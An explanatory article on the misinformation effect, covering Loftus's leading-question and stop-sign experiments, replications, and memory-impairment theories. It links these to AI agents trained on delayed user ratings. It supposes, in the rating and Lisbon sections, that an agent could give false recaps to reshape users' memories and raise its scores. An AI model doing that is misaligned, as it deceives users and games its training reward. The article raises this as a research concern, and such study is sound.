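# The misinformation effect and false memories induced by AI

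## Background: how people remember events and how AI systems learn from ratings

The misinformation effect occurs when false information that people receive after an event makes their memory reports of it less accurate. For example, someone might watch a car halt at a stop sign, read an account that mentions a yield sign, and later report having seen a yield sign. Post-event information is anything a person learns about an event after experiencing it, and it can improve a memory report when it is true. The American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus began publishing experiments on the misinformation effect in the early 1970s. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) recount in *The history of an idea* that many hundreds of studies have since followed the same basic plan.

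In most of those studies, the false information came from a questioner, a written account or another witness. Since 2024, researchers have also tested chatbots, AI-written summaries and AI-edited images as sources. AI agents, which are language models that can act through other software as well as converse, could be another source. An agent takes part in the event that its user will later remember. It may discuss the event with the user afterwards, and its developer may then train it on the user's rating.

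### Memory as reconstruction

The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), a report on eyewitness evidence, divides memory for events into three processes. Encoding places what a person perceives into memory, storage keeps it there, and retrieval brings it back to mind, often in response to a cue. Each process loses or alters material. People encode only what they attend to, and their expectations can distort even that. Stored memories then fade, fastest at the start. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, cites Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century experiments with nonsense syllables, in which two-thirds of the material was forgotten after 24 hours. Memories of meaningful events fade at different rates, but follow the same general curve.

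A good deal of new material enters a memory during retrieval, when a person recalls it. People recounting an experience smooth over inconsistencies and borrow from other people's accounts, usually without noticing, and they may later remember the altered version.

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett gave the classic demonstration in his 1932 book *Remembering*. *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) describes the procedure. Bartlett had students, colleagues and other Cambridge residents read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", twice. They wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later and again after increasingly long intervals, in one case ten years. He chose a story that would puzzle them. In it, two young men go to the river to hunt seals and meet a war party in canoes. One joins the fight and hears that he has been shot, but he feels nothing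 and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He dies at sunrise when something black comes out of his mouth.

Few retellings were accurate. Most of the changes appeared in the first retelling, which set the outline for the rest. In later ones, readers dropped details and replaced odd elements with familiar ones. Seal hunting became fishing, and canoes became boats. One reader decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which made the story easier to follow. Bartlett concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction". A person starts with a general impression and a few striking details, then builds the rest from a schema, an organised body of past experience about how such things usually go.

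Textbooks often cite Bartlett's work as evidence that memory is always unreliable, but Ost and Costall show in *Misremembering Bartlett* that neither his data nor his theory supports this claim. His readers were recalling a deliberately strange text, and one of them still remembered two of its proper names after ten years. Under schema theory, people should remember material fairly well if it fits what they already know, and distort it to fit if it only partly does.

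Several partial replications of Bartlett's finding failed, but Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely and replicated it. They tested participants after 15 minutes, one week and six months. Participants forgot more of the story over time, and a growing share of what they recalled was distorted.

Recalling an event can also change how people later remember it. In *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024) played the same story to 114 students and asked half of them to write it down soon afterwards. Twelve hours later, everyone recalled it. Among students who had stayed awake, those who had written the story down earlier produced about 1.3 more accurate statements than the others. They also made about 1.3 more inferences, such as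 writing that one of the young men climbed into the canoe, which the story never mentions, but they added fewer wholly new elements. So a conversation about a past event may well help people both remember more of it accurately and fill gaps in their memory with guesses, even if nobody says anything false.

### The three-step experiment

Bartlett also tested suggestion in another experiment, in which 20 people looked at pictures of five military men and later answered questions, some of which hinted at details that the face did not have. Details from elsewhere entered their descriptions, more often from general knowledge of faces than from the other pictures. But Bartlett had no comparison that would isolate the effect of the hints, whereas the modern experiment includes one.

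The modern version has three steps:

1. **The event.** Participants watch a film or a series of slides, for instance of a traffic accident.
2. **Post-event information.** They read an account of the event or answer questions about it, and some of the details are false. In *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory*, the experimenters presented the account as the work of another eyewitness and gave no warning that it might differ from the pictures.
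3. **The test.** Participants answer questions about the event, with instructions to rely on what they originally saw. In the standard test the choices include the original detail (stop sign) and the suggested one (yield sign).

Suppose 40% of the people who read about a yield sign now choose it. To judge the effect of what they read, the experimenter needs to know how often people would have made the mistake anyway. Some may never have looked at the sign, others may have forgotten it, and anyone who guesses between two options will be wrong half the time.

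For this reason the test mixes two kinds of question. Critical items ask about details the account misled participants about. Control items ask about details the account did not mention or mentioned only in neutral words ("a traffic sign"), and they show how well the same people remember the rest of the event. But details differ in difficulty, and a sign in the middle of the picture may be easier to recall than the colour of a parked car. Experimenters can avoid this problem by adding an unmisled group, which answers the same questions without having read the falsehoods. They can also largely avoid it with a single group by rotating the details, so that the sign is a critical item for half the participants and a control item for the rest. Of the studies in the systematic review *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, seven rotated items in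 this way and two compared separate groups.

The misinformation effect is the difference between people's accuracy without the false information and their accuracy with it. Its measured size depends on what the unmisled participants read instead. The review *False memories in forensic psychology* describes two options, a neutral account and one that states the true detail. *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event* reports an experiment that used both, with a laboratory stand-in for a traumatic event. When participants recalled details in response to cues, their odds of being right were 2.35 times as high on control items, where the account was neutral, as on misled items (roughly 63% correct against 42% at the baseline of the statistical model). On items where the account had repeated the truth, the odds were 4.06 times as high as on misled items.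 The second ratio is larger because it adds the benefit of a true reminder to the harm of a false one, so the first is the better measure of harm.

A wrong answer on a critical item can come from different states of mind, including false memory and false belief. A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently, although studies vary in what they count as one. A false belief is weaker because the person accepts that something happened without recollecting it. Someone who picks the yield sign because the written account seemed trustworthy may have a false belief without a false memory.

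Source monitoring is judging where a remembered detail came from. In an example of its failure from the National Academies, a witness learns from the police that a suspect has a goatee and later remembers seeing the goatee at the scene. Confidence is how sure people are of their answers, and it can rise even when accuracy does not. In the case of Uriah Courtney, a Californian sentenced to life in prison, the victim first said his photograph was the "most similar" in the set and that she was 60% confident, but at the trial she was sure. DNA evidence cleared him after he had served eight years.

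Researchers therefore often ask participants not only what they saw but also how confident they are and where they encountered each detail. Psychologists have argued for decades about what happens to the original memory, and even these answers don't settle the question.

### How a rating trains a model

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. It calculates these probabilities using a very large set of internal numbers, which developers adjust during training. They first train the model to predict existing text, then train it on feedback about its own output. Some of this feedback comes from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. When no automatic check exists, developers can use human ratings, which may be a thumbs-up, a score from one to five, or a choice between two answers.

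One common method has three stages. People rate a sample of outputs. The developer then fits a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating that a given output would receive, because people cannot rate every output that training requires. Finally the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The name for the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In symbols, training looks for the version of the model that makes the average of

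*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* · *d*

as large as possible. Here *x* is the request, *y* the response and *r* the predicted rating. The term *d* measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and *β* sets how heavily that movement counts against it.

This calculation does not include the reasons behind a rating. Two ratings of four out of five have the same value, even if one user was judging the work and the other was in a good mood. Developers can reduce the problem with clearer questions, trained raters and separate accuracy checks, but each rating is still a single number.

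Users give most ratings soon after an exchange, often while they can still see it on the screen. A delayed rating is one that the user gives later, from memory. Delayed ratings are useful because they can reflect what the user learned after the exchange, such as whether a recommended hotel was pleasant to stay in or whether an answer they first liked turned out to be wrong.

The delay also changes what the score measures, from the interaction as the user has just experienced it to the interaction as the user remembers it. That memory depends on how much has faded, what the user assumes such interactions are usually like, and anything the user has heard about the interaction since. Loftus and colleagues note that people accept false information more readily when it arrives after a long interval, perhaps because they are less able to notice that it conflicts with what they saw. If the later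 information comes from the agent, training can change what the agent tells users, so the agent might come to earn higher scores by influencing what they remember as well as by what it did for them.

The laboratory results may not apply to ratings, because the experiments above measured reports of particular details, such as a sign or an event in a story, and a rating is an overall judgement. A user could misremember several details of an exchange and still give the same score they would have given with a perfect memory of it.

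### A trip, a recap and a rating

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to book a weekend in Lisbon, with a flight that lands before noon on Saturday, a hotel near the river and a total cost below €600. The agent finds a suitable hotel and keeps to the budget, but it books a flight that lands at four in the afternoon. The user notices this in the confirmation and is annoyed, but decides to go anyway. A week after the booking, when the trip is over, the two discuss it, and the agent gives a recap, a statement to the user about what happened in their earlier interaction. The user then rates the agent's handling of the booking from one to five, and the developer adds the score to the training data.

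The case follows the same order as the laboratory experiment. The booking session is the event, the recap is the post-event information, and the delayed rating comes where the memory test would. A researcher could also add a memory test alongside the rating. The critical item is the user's requested arrival time. In an accurate recap, the agent would say that the user wanted to land before noon and that it booked a later flight. In a false recap, it might say that the user had asked only to arrive on Saturday. In an unsupported recap, it might say that the morning flights were full when it had never checked them. Questions about the hotel and the budget could serve as control items, as long as the recap omits those details or mentions them only neutrally.

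Unlike a witness to a filmed accident, the user can check the recap against the original conversation and the confirmation, though users may not do so. A researcher would have more trouble telling from a single rating whether the recap changed the user's memory. A user who gives four stars after a false recap might now remember asking for any Saturday flight, or might remember the error clearly and have enjoyed the weekend anyway. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to randomly assign many users to accurate, false and neutral recaps of comparable bookings, then ask what they remember and how satisfied they are. A further group with no recap would show the effect of the conversation alone.

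## Leading questions and misleading accounts of an event

The earliest modern experiments on the misinformation effect gave people new information through the wording of a question. A leading question suggests an answer or assumes a fact that has not been established. Courts restrict such questions because they can change a witness's answers. Psychologists wanted to know whether they also change the witness's later answer to a different, neutral question.

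### One verb in a question

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students wrote an account of the accident and answered questions about it. Nine students read the question "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?", and each of four other groups of nine read it with a different verb. The average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The true speed made much less difference. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the average estimate was 37.7 mph for a collision at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one at 40 mph.

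Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. A student who was unsure whether to say 30 or 40 mph might take "smashed" as a hint and give the higher number, with no change in memory. Or the verb might lead the student to remember a more violent crash, and the student should then also falsely remember other things that go with violent crashes.

The second experiment tested this prediction with 150 students, who all watched the same film. Fifty then answered the "smashed" question and gave an average estimate of 10.46 mph. Another fifty answered the "hit" question and gave an average estimate of 8.00 mph. The other fifty answered no question about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, all the students answered ten questions, including "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none. Sixteen students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group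 and six in the group with no speed question.

So the verb affected the answer to a different question a week later, which is hard to explain as a momentary hint about speed. Loftus and Palmer also compared students who had given similar speed estimates. Among those who had estimated 6 to 10 mph, for example, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass and 9% of the "hit" group did. They concluded that what people see and what they hear afterwards can merge into one memory, and that people may not know which source a detail came from. Still, 34 of the 50 people in the "smashed" group correctly said they had seen no glass.

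The film's sound may have contributed to the result. Rolf Zwaan, a psychologist who is organising a replication in about 20 languages, interviewed Loftus. He writes in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that she recalled viewers may have heard glass breaking, although they did not see it. Every group watched the same film, so the sound alone could not explain the difference between them. But some of the students who said yes may have combined a real sound with the suggestion of a violent crash.

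### How a question can introduce an object

The word "smashed" exaggerated a collision that did happen. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) went further and asked about things that were not in the film. In one experiment, 150 students watched a film of a car accident. Loftus asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, although the film showed no barn. The other half answered the same question without the mention of a barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

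The question about the sports car presupposes a barn without stating that there was one, meaning that the question only makes sense if the barn exists. Anyone who answers with a speed, whether 30 mph or 60 mph, accepts that there was one. To reject the barn, they would have to stop thinking about speed and object to the wording.

In Loftus's account, a listener takes the phrase "the barn" to refer to something already in memory. If the listener remembers a barn, recalling it may strengthen that memory. If not, the listener may treat the barn as new information and add it to memory. To judge the car's speed, the listener may also picture the car driving past a barn, and later mistake that image for part of the film.

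In an earlier experiment in the same paper, a question that mentioned a real stop sign raised the share of students who later reported seeing the sign from 35% to 53%. The question could have strengthened their original memory or added the sign to it. The students had no original memory of a barn to strengthen, so Loftus argued that they must have added something.

Loftus tested whether people reported a barn simply because the word had become familiar. They might remember a week later that they had come across something about a barn and conclude that they had seen one. She showed 150 people a film in which a car hits a baby carriage and asked some of them about five things that were not in it. One group answered direct questions, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another answered questions that assumed those things were there, such as "Did you see the children getting on the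 school bus?" A third group answered only the 40 filler questions that all three groups received. A week later, everyone answered the direct questions. On average, 8.4% of the third group said yes to an absent item, compared with 15.6% of the direct-question group and 29.2% of the group whose questions assumed the items were there. The first two figures were not reliably different, so familiarity with the word can explain only a small part of the effect.

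False numbers in a question also affected what people remembered. Students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then answered a question that mentioned either four demonstrators or twelve. A week later, those asked about four remembered 6.4 demonstrators on average, and those asked about twelve remembered 8.85. Only 10% of each group repeated the number from their question, and the difference remained when Loftus excluded them.

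Loftus also describes interviews with 40 people about their own headaches. People asked whether they got headaches "frequently", and if so how often, reported an average of 2.2 a week. People asked the same question with "occasionally" reported 0.7. Nobody knew the true numbers, and the interviews measured only the immediate answer. But these people were summarising their own experience, as a user does when rating an agent, so in that respect the interviews are closer to a rating than the filmed accidents are. In the Lisbon example, an agent could introduce a false claim as the barn question did, by asking whether the late arrival had spoiled Saturday "once the morning flights turned out to be full".

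### Replications of the speed question

The best-known of these findings has replicated poorly. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, asked 1,204 people online the speed question after showing them a nine-second video of a crash. They compared "smashed" with "hit" in two experiments and with "contacted" in a third, and the verb did not significantly change the average estimate in any of them. They list three earlier failures, the first from 1978. Other researchers found the effect only under some conditions, such as when the accident happened in an unfamiliar setting, or only among pupils in their early teens. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, adds a failure from 2017, in which people who had watched a sports collision answered questions with different verbs.

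Holmes and colleagues thought the earlier failures might have occurred because researchers left out a step from the 1974 experiments, in which students described the accident in writing before estimating the speed. Restoring this step made no difference overall, but the length of the description did matter. With each extra word a person wrote, the gap between speed estimates for "smashed" and the milder verb shrank by about 0.1 mph, so the gap would be about 5 or 6 mph smaller among people who wrote 50 more words. People who remembered the crash more fully may have relied less on the verb. Holmes and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but they found the same pattern in both of their data sets.

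They also asked people what speed each verb implies. "Bumped" implied the lowest speed, about 19 mph, compared with 45 mph for "hit". But in 1974, "bumped" produced higher estimates than "hit". The meanings of the words may have shifted in fifty years. The 1974 study also had only nine students per verb, so its ranking could be partly due to chance.

These failures concern the speed that people estimate straight after seeing a crash. Holmes and colleagues asked all their questions in one session, so they did not test whether people report broken glass a week later. Their results also do not count against the experiments with false objects, where the suggestion is a definite claim about the event and researchers can score the answer as right or wrong.

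### The stop sign and the yield sign

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) established the design that most later researchers have used. It reports a pilot study and five experiments with 1,242 participants in total. In most of these experiments, participants watched 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun turns at a junction and knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw the car stopped at a stop sign and half at a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, and the seventeenth was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the sign. The question named the right sign for some participants and the wrong one for others.

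The pilot study showed people one slide at a time. Misled participants said yes to the sign they had seen 71% of the time and to the other sign 70% of the time, so they could not tell the two signs apart. But most people said yes to whichever sign appeared first, which made the result hard to interpret. In the main experiments, people therefore saw the two slides side by side and chose one, which is the standard test.

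In the first experiment, which had 195 participants, 75% of people chose the correct sign after a question that named it, and 41% did after a question that named the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, so misled people did worse than chance. The gap of 34 percentage points includes both the harm from the misleading question and the benefit of the accurate one. The second and fifth experiments also tested people on details that the questions or account had left out, which makes it possible to measure the harm alone.

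| Experiment | True detail mentioned | Detail not mentioned | False detail mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: traffic sign, 195 people | 75% correct | not tested | 41% correct |
| Second: traffic sign, 90 people | 70% correct | 63% correct | 43% correct |
| Fifth: four other details, 80 people | not tested | 71% correct | 55% correct |

By this measure, the false information lowered people's scores by about 20 points for the sign and 15 points for the other details, such as whether skis or a shovel leaned against a tree. The 20-point figure comes from only 30 people per group.

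A misled person might remember the stop sign but choose the yield sign to please the experimenter. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal what the experimenter hopes to find. To test whether participants had responded to such cues, Loftus, Miller and Burns told those in the second experiment what the study was about, then asked which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong sign, only two (12%) now answered both questions correctly.

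A recent replication suggests that part of the effect comes from participants going along with what they are told. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, showed people online a car accident created in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, and in a second session gave them statements from supposed co-witnesses. Misled participants chose the right traffic sign less often than the others, as in the 1978 experiment. The researchers then repeated the experiment with four answer options and had participants bet points on their answers according to their confidence, to discourage them from merely going along with the statements. The effect was smaller but still there. Psychologists have not settled the separate question of what happened to the original memory of the sign.

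### The average effect and its spread

*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* is a meta-analysis of 480 studies from 1975 to 2025, with 59,079 participants in total. It expresses the effect as *g*, the difference in accuracy between misled and unmisled conditions divided by the typical spread of scores. The average *g* is 0.735 (95% confidence interval 0.663 to 0.808). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical misled person is less accurate than about 77% of unmisled people.

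The underlying effects vary widely. The meta-analysis estimates their variance at 0.697, which makes their standard deviation about 0.83, larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly one in five would be zero or run in the opposite direction. The meta-analysis suggests that "the misinformation effect" may be a group of related effects, caused partly by memory and partly by how people decide what to report. The average is therefore a weak predictor of how strong the effect would be in a new setting, such as a user's conversation with an agent.

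The way researchers choose materials may also raise the average. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023), studying repeated misinformation, piloted 14 false details and dropped two because one or both had lowered accuracy by less than five points. This is sensible in a study of what strengthens the effect, but it means that the 21-point effect of the remaining details comes from falsehoods selected partly because they worked.

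### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The third experiment of 1978 tested the effect of timing on 648 students, who chose between the two signs 20 minutes, a day, two days or a week after seeing the slides. The questionnaire named the wrong sign for a third of them, the right sign for another third and no sign for the rest. Half of each group answered the questionnaire right after the slides, and half just before the test. A further group answered the questionnaire and took the test right after the slides. Among the misled students, 46% chose the right sign if they had received the false information early, compared with 31.5% if they had received it just before the test. Loftus, Miller and Burns explain that the original memory had faded by then, and a weaker memory should be easier to alter.

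The experiment can't fully support that explanation. Late misinformation was further from the slides but also closer to the test, so it may have had more influence simply because it was fresh. The researchers say in a footnote that separating the two intervals would have required nearly three times as many students. Among people whose questionnaire did not mention a sign, those who answered it early scored about 15 points higher on the test at the two shorter delays than those who answered it late, perhaps because the early questions made them review the accident. Some of the advantage of answering early among misled people could have the same cause. In the Lisbon case, a recap a week after the booking and just before the rating would combine a faded memory with a fresh suggestion.

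The effect of timing may also depend on the material. Loftus, Miller and Burns cite an experiment by Dooling and Christiaansen (1977) in which the later information was the name of a famous person. The name distorted memory more when it came before the delay than after it, and neither team could explain why their results differed.

The same experiment gives some evidence of how long the effect lasts. Early misinformation did the most harm at first, when misled people scored well below 50%. After a week they scored close to 50%, but people who had read nothing about the sign had fallen to that level within two days, so little or no difference remained. Yet some people reported the broken glass and the barn a week after the film, because of questions they had answered straight after it. The form of the test may explain this. People who forget both signs and have to pick one will guess, whether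 or not they were misled. When asked whether they saw a barn, people who never read about one mostly say no, so even a modest number of false reports stands out.

Repeating misinformation increases its effect on memory. O'Donnell and colleagues showed 267 students a 20-minute excerpt from a television drama about a bank robbery, followed by three transcripts of interviews with witnesses. Students who read a false detail in one transcript later chose the right answer 56% of the time, compared with 46% for those who read it in all three. In a second experiment, with video interviews, the figures were 61% and 54%, although another comparison in that experiment found no reliable difference. Across 19 results from 12 studies, the average effect of repetition was *g* = 0.38.

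One witness repeating the falsehood three times had the same effect as three witnesses each saying it once. People seem to rely on how easily a claim comes to mind and pay little attention to who made it. So an AI agent that repeated the same mistake in several messages might have as much influence as several people who agreed.

How peripheral a detail is may matter because people attend less to details that aren't central to an event. Loftus, Miller and Burns considered the traffic sign peripheral, and they asked 90 other people to fill in a diagram of the scene to check how many had noticed it. Of those who had seen a stop sign, 60% drew it when the diagram included a car near the junction, and 36% drew it when the diagram had no car. But none of their experiments compared central details with peripheral ones.

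*Perceptual Load Affects Eyewitness Accuracy and Susceptibility to Leading Questions* (2016) provides more direct evidence on attention by comparing scenes that made light or heavy demands on perception. A leading question raised the average estimate of a car's speed from 30 to 40.5 km/h under light demands and from 22.7 to 71.9 km/h under heavy ones. False reports of a stop sign rose from 15.8% to 54.5% under light demands and from 30.8% to 88.5% under heavy ones, although these two increases were not reliably different. Participants were answering the leading questions themselves, so the results do not show how much anyone's memory had changed.

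People are also more easily misled by a source they consider credible. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980) gave people false information about a car accident they had seen in slides. People largely rejected the information when it appeared to come from the driver's lawyer, but accepted it when they did not know its source. Smith and Ellsworth (1987) found that misleading questions influenced people more when they thought the questioner knew about the crime than when they thought the questioner knew nothing about it.

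What psychologists call discrepancy detection could explain several of these findings. People's memories are more likely to change if they don't immediately notice that new information conflicts with the original event. Delay and poor attention make a conflict harder to notice. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986) found that people who took longer to read a misleading account noticed more of its errors and resisted them better. Holmes and colleagues may have found a similar effect with the speed question. In their last experiment, people who considered "smashed" far more severe than "contacted" were less influenced by the choice of verb, perhaps because "smashed" clearly did not fit the crash they had watched.

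People can notice that an account conflicts with their memory and still accept it, for instance by thinking, "I remember a stop sign, but the questionnaire says yield, so I must be wrong." In 1979, Loftus reported that people rejected falsehoods that contradicted something obvious, and that a blatant falsehood made them more resistant to misinformation (an "inoculation effect"). But O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated the experiment in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?* and found neither result, as Loftus (2025) acknowledges in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*

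People with weak memories of an event seem easier to mislead, yet in the meta-analysis the effect was larger in studies where unmisled people were more accurate. Both can be true because the effect is a loss of accuracy. People who never took in a detail are already guessing, so a false account can't lower their accuracy much. Accuracy can fall further among people who remember the detail well, even if each of them is harder to persuade.

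A person's condition during the event also affects how susceptible they are to misinformation. A 2025 review by Loftus and colleagues describes an experiment in which people who had gone without sleep before seeing a crime formed more false memories, while losing sleep only between the crime and the misinformation had no such effect. People who were drunk when they watched a staged theft were more suggestible a week later, when they were sober. Older adults and young children tend to be more susceptible than young adults. An exceptional memory may offer no protection, since people who can recall their own past in extraordinary detail accepted misinformation as often as anyone else.

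Misled people can't rely on their confidence to judge which of their answers are wrong. In a 1978 study, people who had read the false information just before the test were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. In the first experiment by O'Donnell and colleagues, people's accuracy on neutral details rose with their confidence, but their accuracy on details they had been misled about was close to chance at every level of confidence. In the second experiment, their accuracy on those details was clearly better than chance only when they were most confident.

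### Talking to another witness

In all these experiments, the false information came from a questionnaire, a written account or a recording. Real witnesses also talk to each other. After the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh in 2003, witnesses waited together in a room and discussed what they had seen, although the police had told them not to. They influenced one another's descriptions, and the police began searching for a man who did not match the killer on the security footage. Psychologists call this influence memory conformity. A discussion between witnesses is the closest human counterpart to a conversation with a chatbot about a shared event, because each side can ask, answer and object.

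Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) tested conformity between co-witnesses by showing the two people in each pair different films of the same event. Each film contained details that the other lacked, but the participants believed they had seen the same one. Some pairs discussed the event before each person recalled it alone. Of the people who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail that they could only have learned from their partner. Adults aged 60 to 80 were no more likely to do so than those aged 18 to 30. Loftus and colleagues cite later experiments by Garry and colleagues (2008) and Ito and colleagues (2019) that also found this conformity.

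People who have just given the right answer about an event can change it after talking to another witness. Wright, Self and Justice (2000) showed pairs of people photographs of a crime, with an accomplice in one person's set but not in the other's. Nearly everyone was accurate when asked alone. After discussing the crime, 79% of the pairs agreed on whether there had been an accomplice, so one person in each of those pairs, almost always the less confident one, had accepted something that their own photographs contradicted.

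People may go along with another person's account of an event because they want to avoid an argument or because they think the other person knows better. Those who want to avoid an argument may agree aloud but keep their own memory. Whether people defer to the other person's knowledge depends on how well they think each of them saw the event. Allan, Midjord and colleagues (2012) found that people conformed more when they believed their partner had seen the scene for longer. Gabbert, Memon and Wright (2006) found that the person who mentioned a detail first tended to resist correction, and the other person tended to adopt that detail. People also accepted extra details more readily than details that contradicted what they had seen, perhaps because they assumed they had missed something.

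An agent giving a recap would often be in the more influential position on all three counts. It speaks first, and the user has good reason to think it has a complete record of the conversation. It can also add claims the user doesn't remember, such as a search for morning flights. But a user may feel less social pressure to agree with software than with a person. An accurate partner can also help, since people who hear true details in a discussion later recall the event more accurately.

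It is less clear whether conversation misleads people more than text does. O'Donnell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which misinformation had more effect when people met its source face to face. In their own experiments, false details lowered accuracy by 18 points when students read transcripts and by 14 when they watched the same interviews on video. The readers and viewers were separate groups of students, and the witnesses on video could not respond to the viewers.

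## What happens to the original memory

When people who saw a stop sign later report a yield sign, their memory of the stop sign may be lost, inaccessible or intact, or it may never have formed. Loftus and Hoffman (1989), in *Misinformation and Memory*, illustrate the problem with an invented witness, Mike, who sees a robber take a hammer from a hardware store. Another customer, Maria, tells him that the robber took a screwdriver. When the police ask Mike which of the two tools he saw, he says the screwdriver.

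Mike could name the wrong tool to the police for any of four reasons. He may have missed the hammer and repeated what Maria told him. He may remember both the hammer and the tool Maria mentioned, but trust her more than himself. He may have missed the hammer, not heard Maria, and guessed. Or he may have remembered the hammer until Maria's remark damaged the memory. His answer alone would not show which of these happened.

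### The rival explanations

In the 1970s, Loftus and her co-workers argued that a false account overwrites the original memory. On this view, a person stores one record of the accident, "yield" replaces "stop" in that record, and no trace of the stop sign remains.

Bekerian and Bowers (1983) and Christiaansen and Ochalek (1983) thought that both signs stay in memory but that misled people fail to retrieve the original one. Bekerian and Bowers blamed a lack of suitable cues during the test. Another possibility is blocking, in which the newer memory comes to mind first and makes the older one harder to recall. Psychologists call both overwriting and failures of access "memory impairment" because in both cases the false account leaves people less able to remember what they saw.

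A different explanation is that people remember the suggested detail but are wrong about where it came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argue that people use flexible standards to infer a memory's source from what remembering it is like, sometimes wrongly. The usual experiment makes this mistake easy. *Effects of Instructions and Delay of Recall on Memory* (Gamble, 1999) explains that the slides and the later account cover the same topic, often close together in time and in the same setting. Someone who recalls a suggested yield sign may therefore think it was in the slides.

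McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) argued that the false account need not change the original memory. Many people never store a given detail, or forget it for reasons unrelated to the account, and then report what they were told because they have no other information. Others remember the detail but defer to the account. This explanation is often called report bias, because the false information changes what people say without changing what they remember.

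Some of these explanations can be true together. If Mike never noticed the hammer and comes to believe that he saw a screwdriver, he has confused the source without losing any memory. If he did notice the hammer, the same confusion could also make the hammer harder to recall. But overwriting can't fully explain the effect. In *The reversed eyewitness suggestibility effect*, Lindsay and Johnson gave people the misleading information before the event, when there was no memory of it to overwrite, and the information still misled them.

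### How people can score lower without losing a memory

McCloskey and Zaragoza's case against the earlier experiments depends on how guessing affects test scores. Suppose 100 people see a stop sign and 40 remember it when they take the test. The other 60 never noticed it or have forgotten it. On the standard test, which offers a stop sign and a yield sign, those 60 guess and 30 are right, so the group scores 70%.

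Another 100 people see the same stop sign and then read about a yield sign. Again 40 remember the stop sign and choose it. Of the 60 who don't, half remember reading about a yield sign and choose that. The remaining 30 guess, and 15 are right. This group scores 55%. The false account has lowered the score by 15 points, although everyone who would have remembered the stop sign still does. The drop comes entirely from the 30 people who chose the yield sign because they had read about it and who would otherwise have guessed.

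McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore designed the modified test, which leaves out the suggested detail. The choices might be a stop sign and a no-entry sign. People who remember only the yield sign from their reading now have no reason to prefer either option, so all 60 guess and both groups score 70%. If the false account had damaged people's memories, the misled group would still do worse. The last row of the table covers the case where 10 of the 40 people lost their memory of the sign because of what they read.

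| Test and group (100 people each) | Remember the stop sign | Choose the suggested sign | Guess correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, not misled | 40 | none on this basis | 30 of 60 | 70% |
| Standard, misled | 40 | 30 | 15 of 30 | 55% |
| Modified, not misled | 40 | not offered | 30 of 60 | 70% |
| Modified, misled, no memories lost | 40 | not offered | 30 of 60 | 70% |
| Modified, misled, 10 memories lost | 30 | not offered | 35 of 70 | 65% |

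The numbers are invented, but they are very close to the 71% and 55% that Loftus, Miller and Burns reported for four details in 1978. Even the 41% in their first experiment could occur without the misleading question causing any memory loss, if nearly everyone who had already forgotten the sign relied on the question. A low score on the standard test shows that people report falsehoods, but not whether they have lost the original memory. An experiment on AI-written summaries also used a standard test, so its result can be interpreted either way.

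People who remember the original detail can lower the score too. Gamble describes a study by Ryan and Geiselman (1991) in which some participants noticed that the account contradicted their own memory. They admitted that they accepted it anyway because they did not believe researchers would deliberately give them false information.

### Results from the modified test

McCloskey and Zaragoza showed people slides of a maintenance man who comes to an office to repair a chair and steals 20 dollars and a calculator. The tool in the slides was a hammer, a wrench or a screwdriver, depending on the version. Participants then read an account that either named the wrong tool or mentioned only "a tool". Finally, they chose between the tool they had seen and one that had appeared in neither the slides nor the account. In six experiments, misleading people about a detail made no significant difference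 to how often they chose correctly. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that they had no evidence of memory impairment.

*Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) lists the scores from all six experiments. On average, people were right 74.5% of the time about control items and 71.5% about items on which they had been misled. They did worse on the misled items in four experiments, by five to seven percentage points, and slightly better in the other two. These results are hard to reconcile with a large loss of memory, but they do not rule out a small one.

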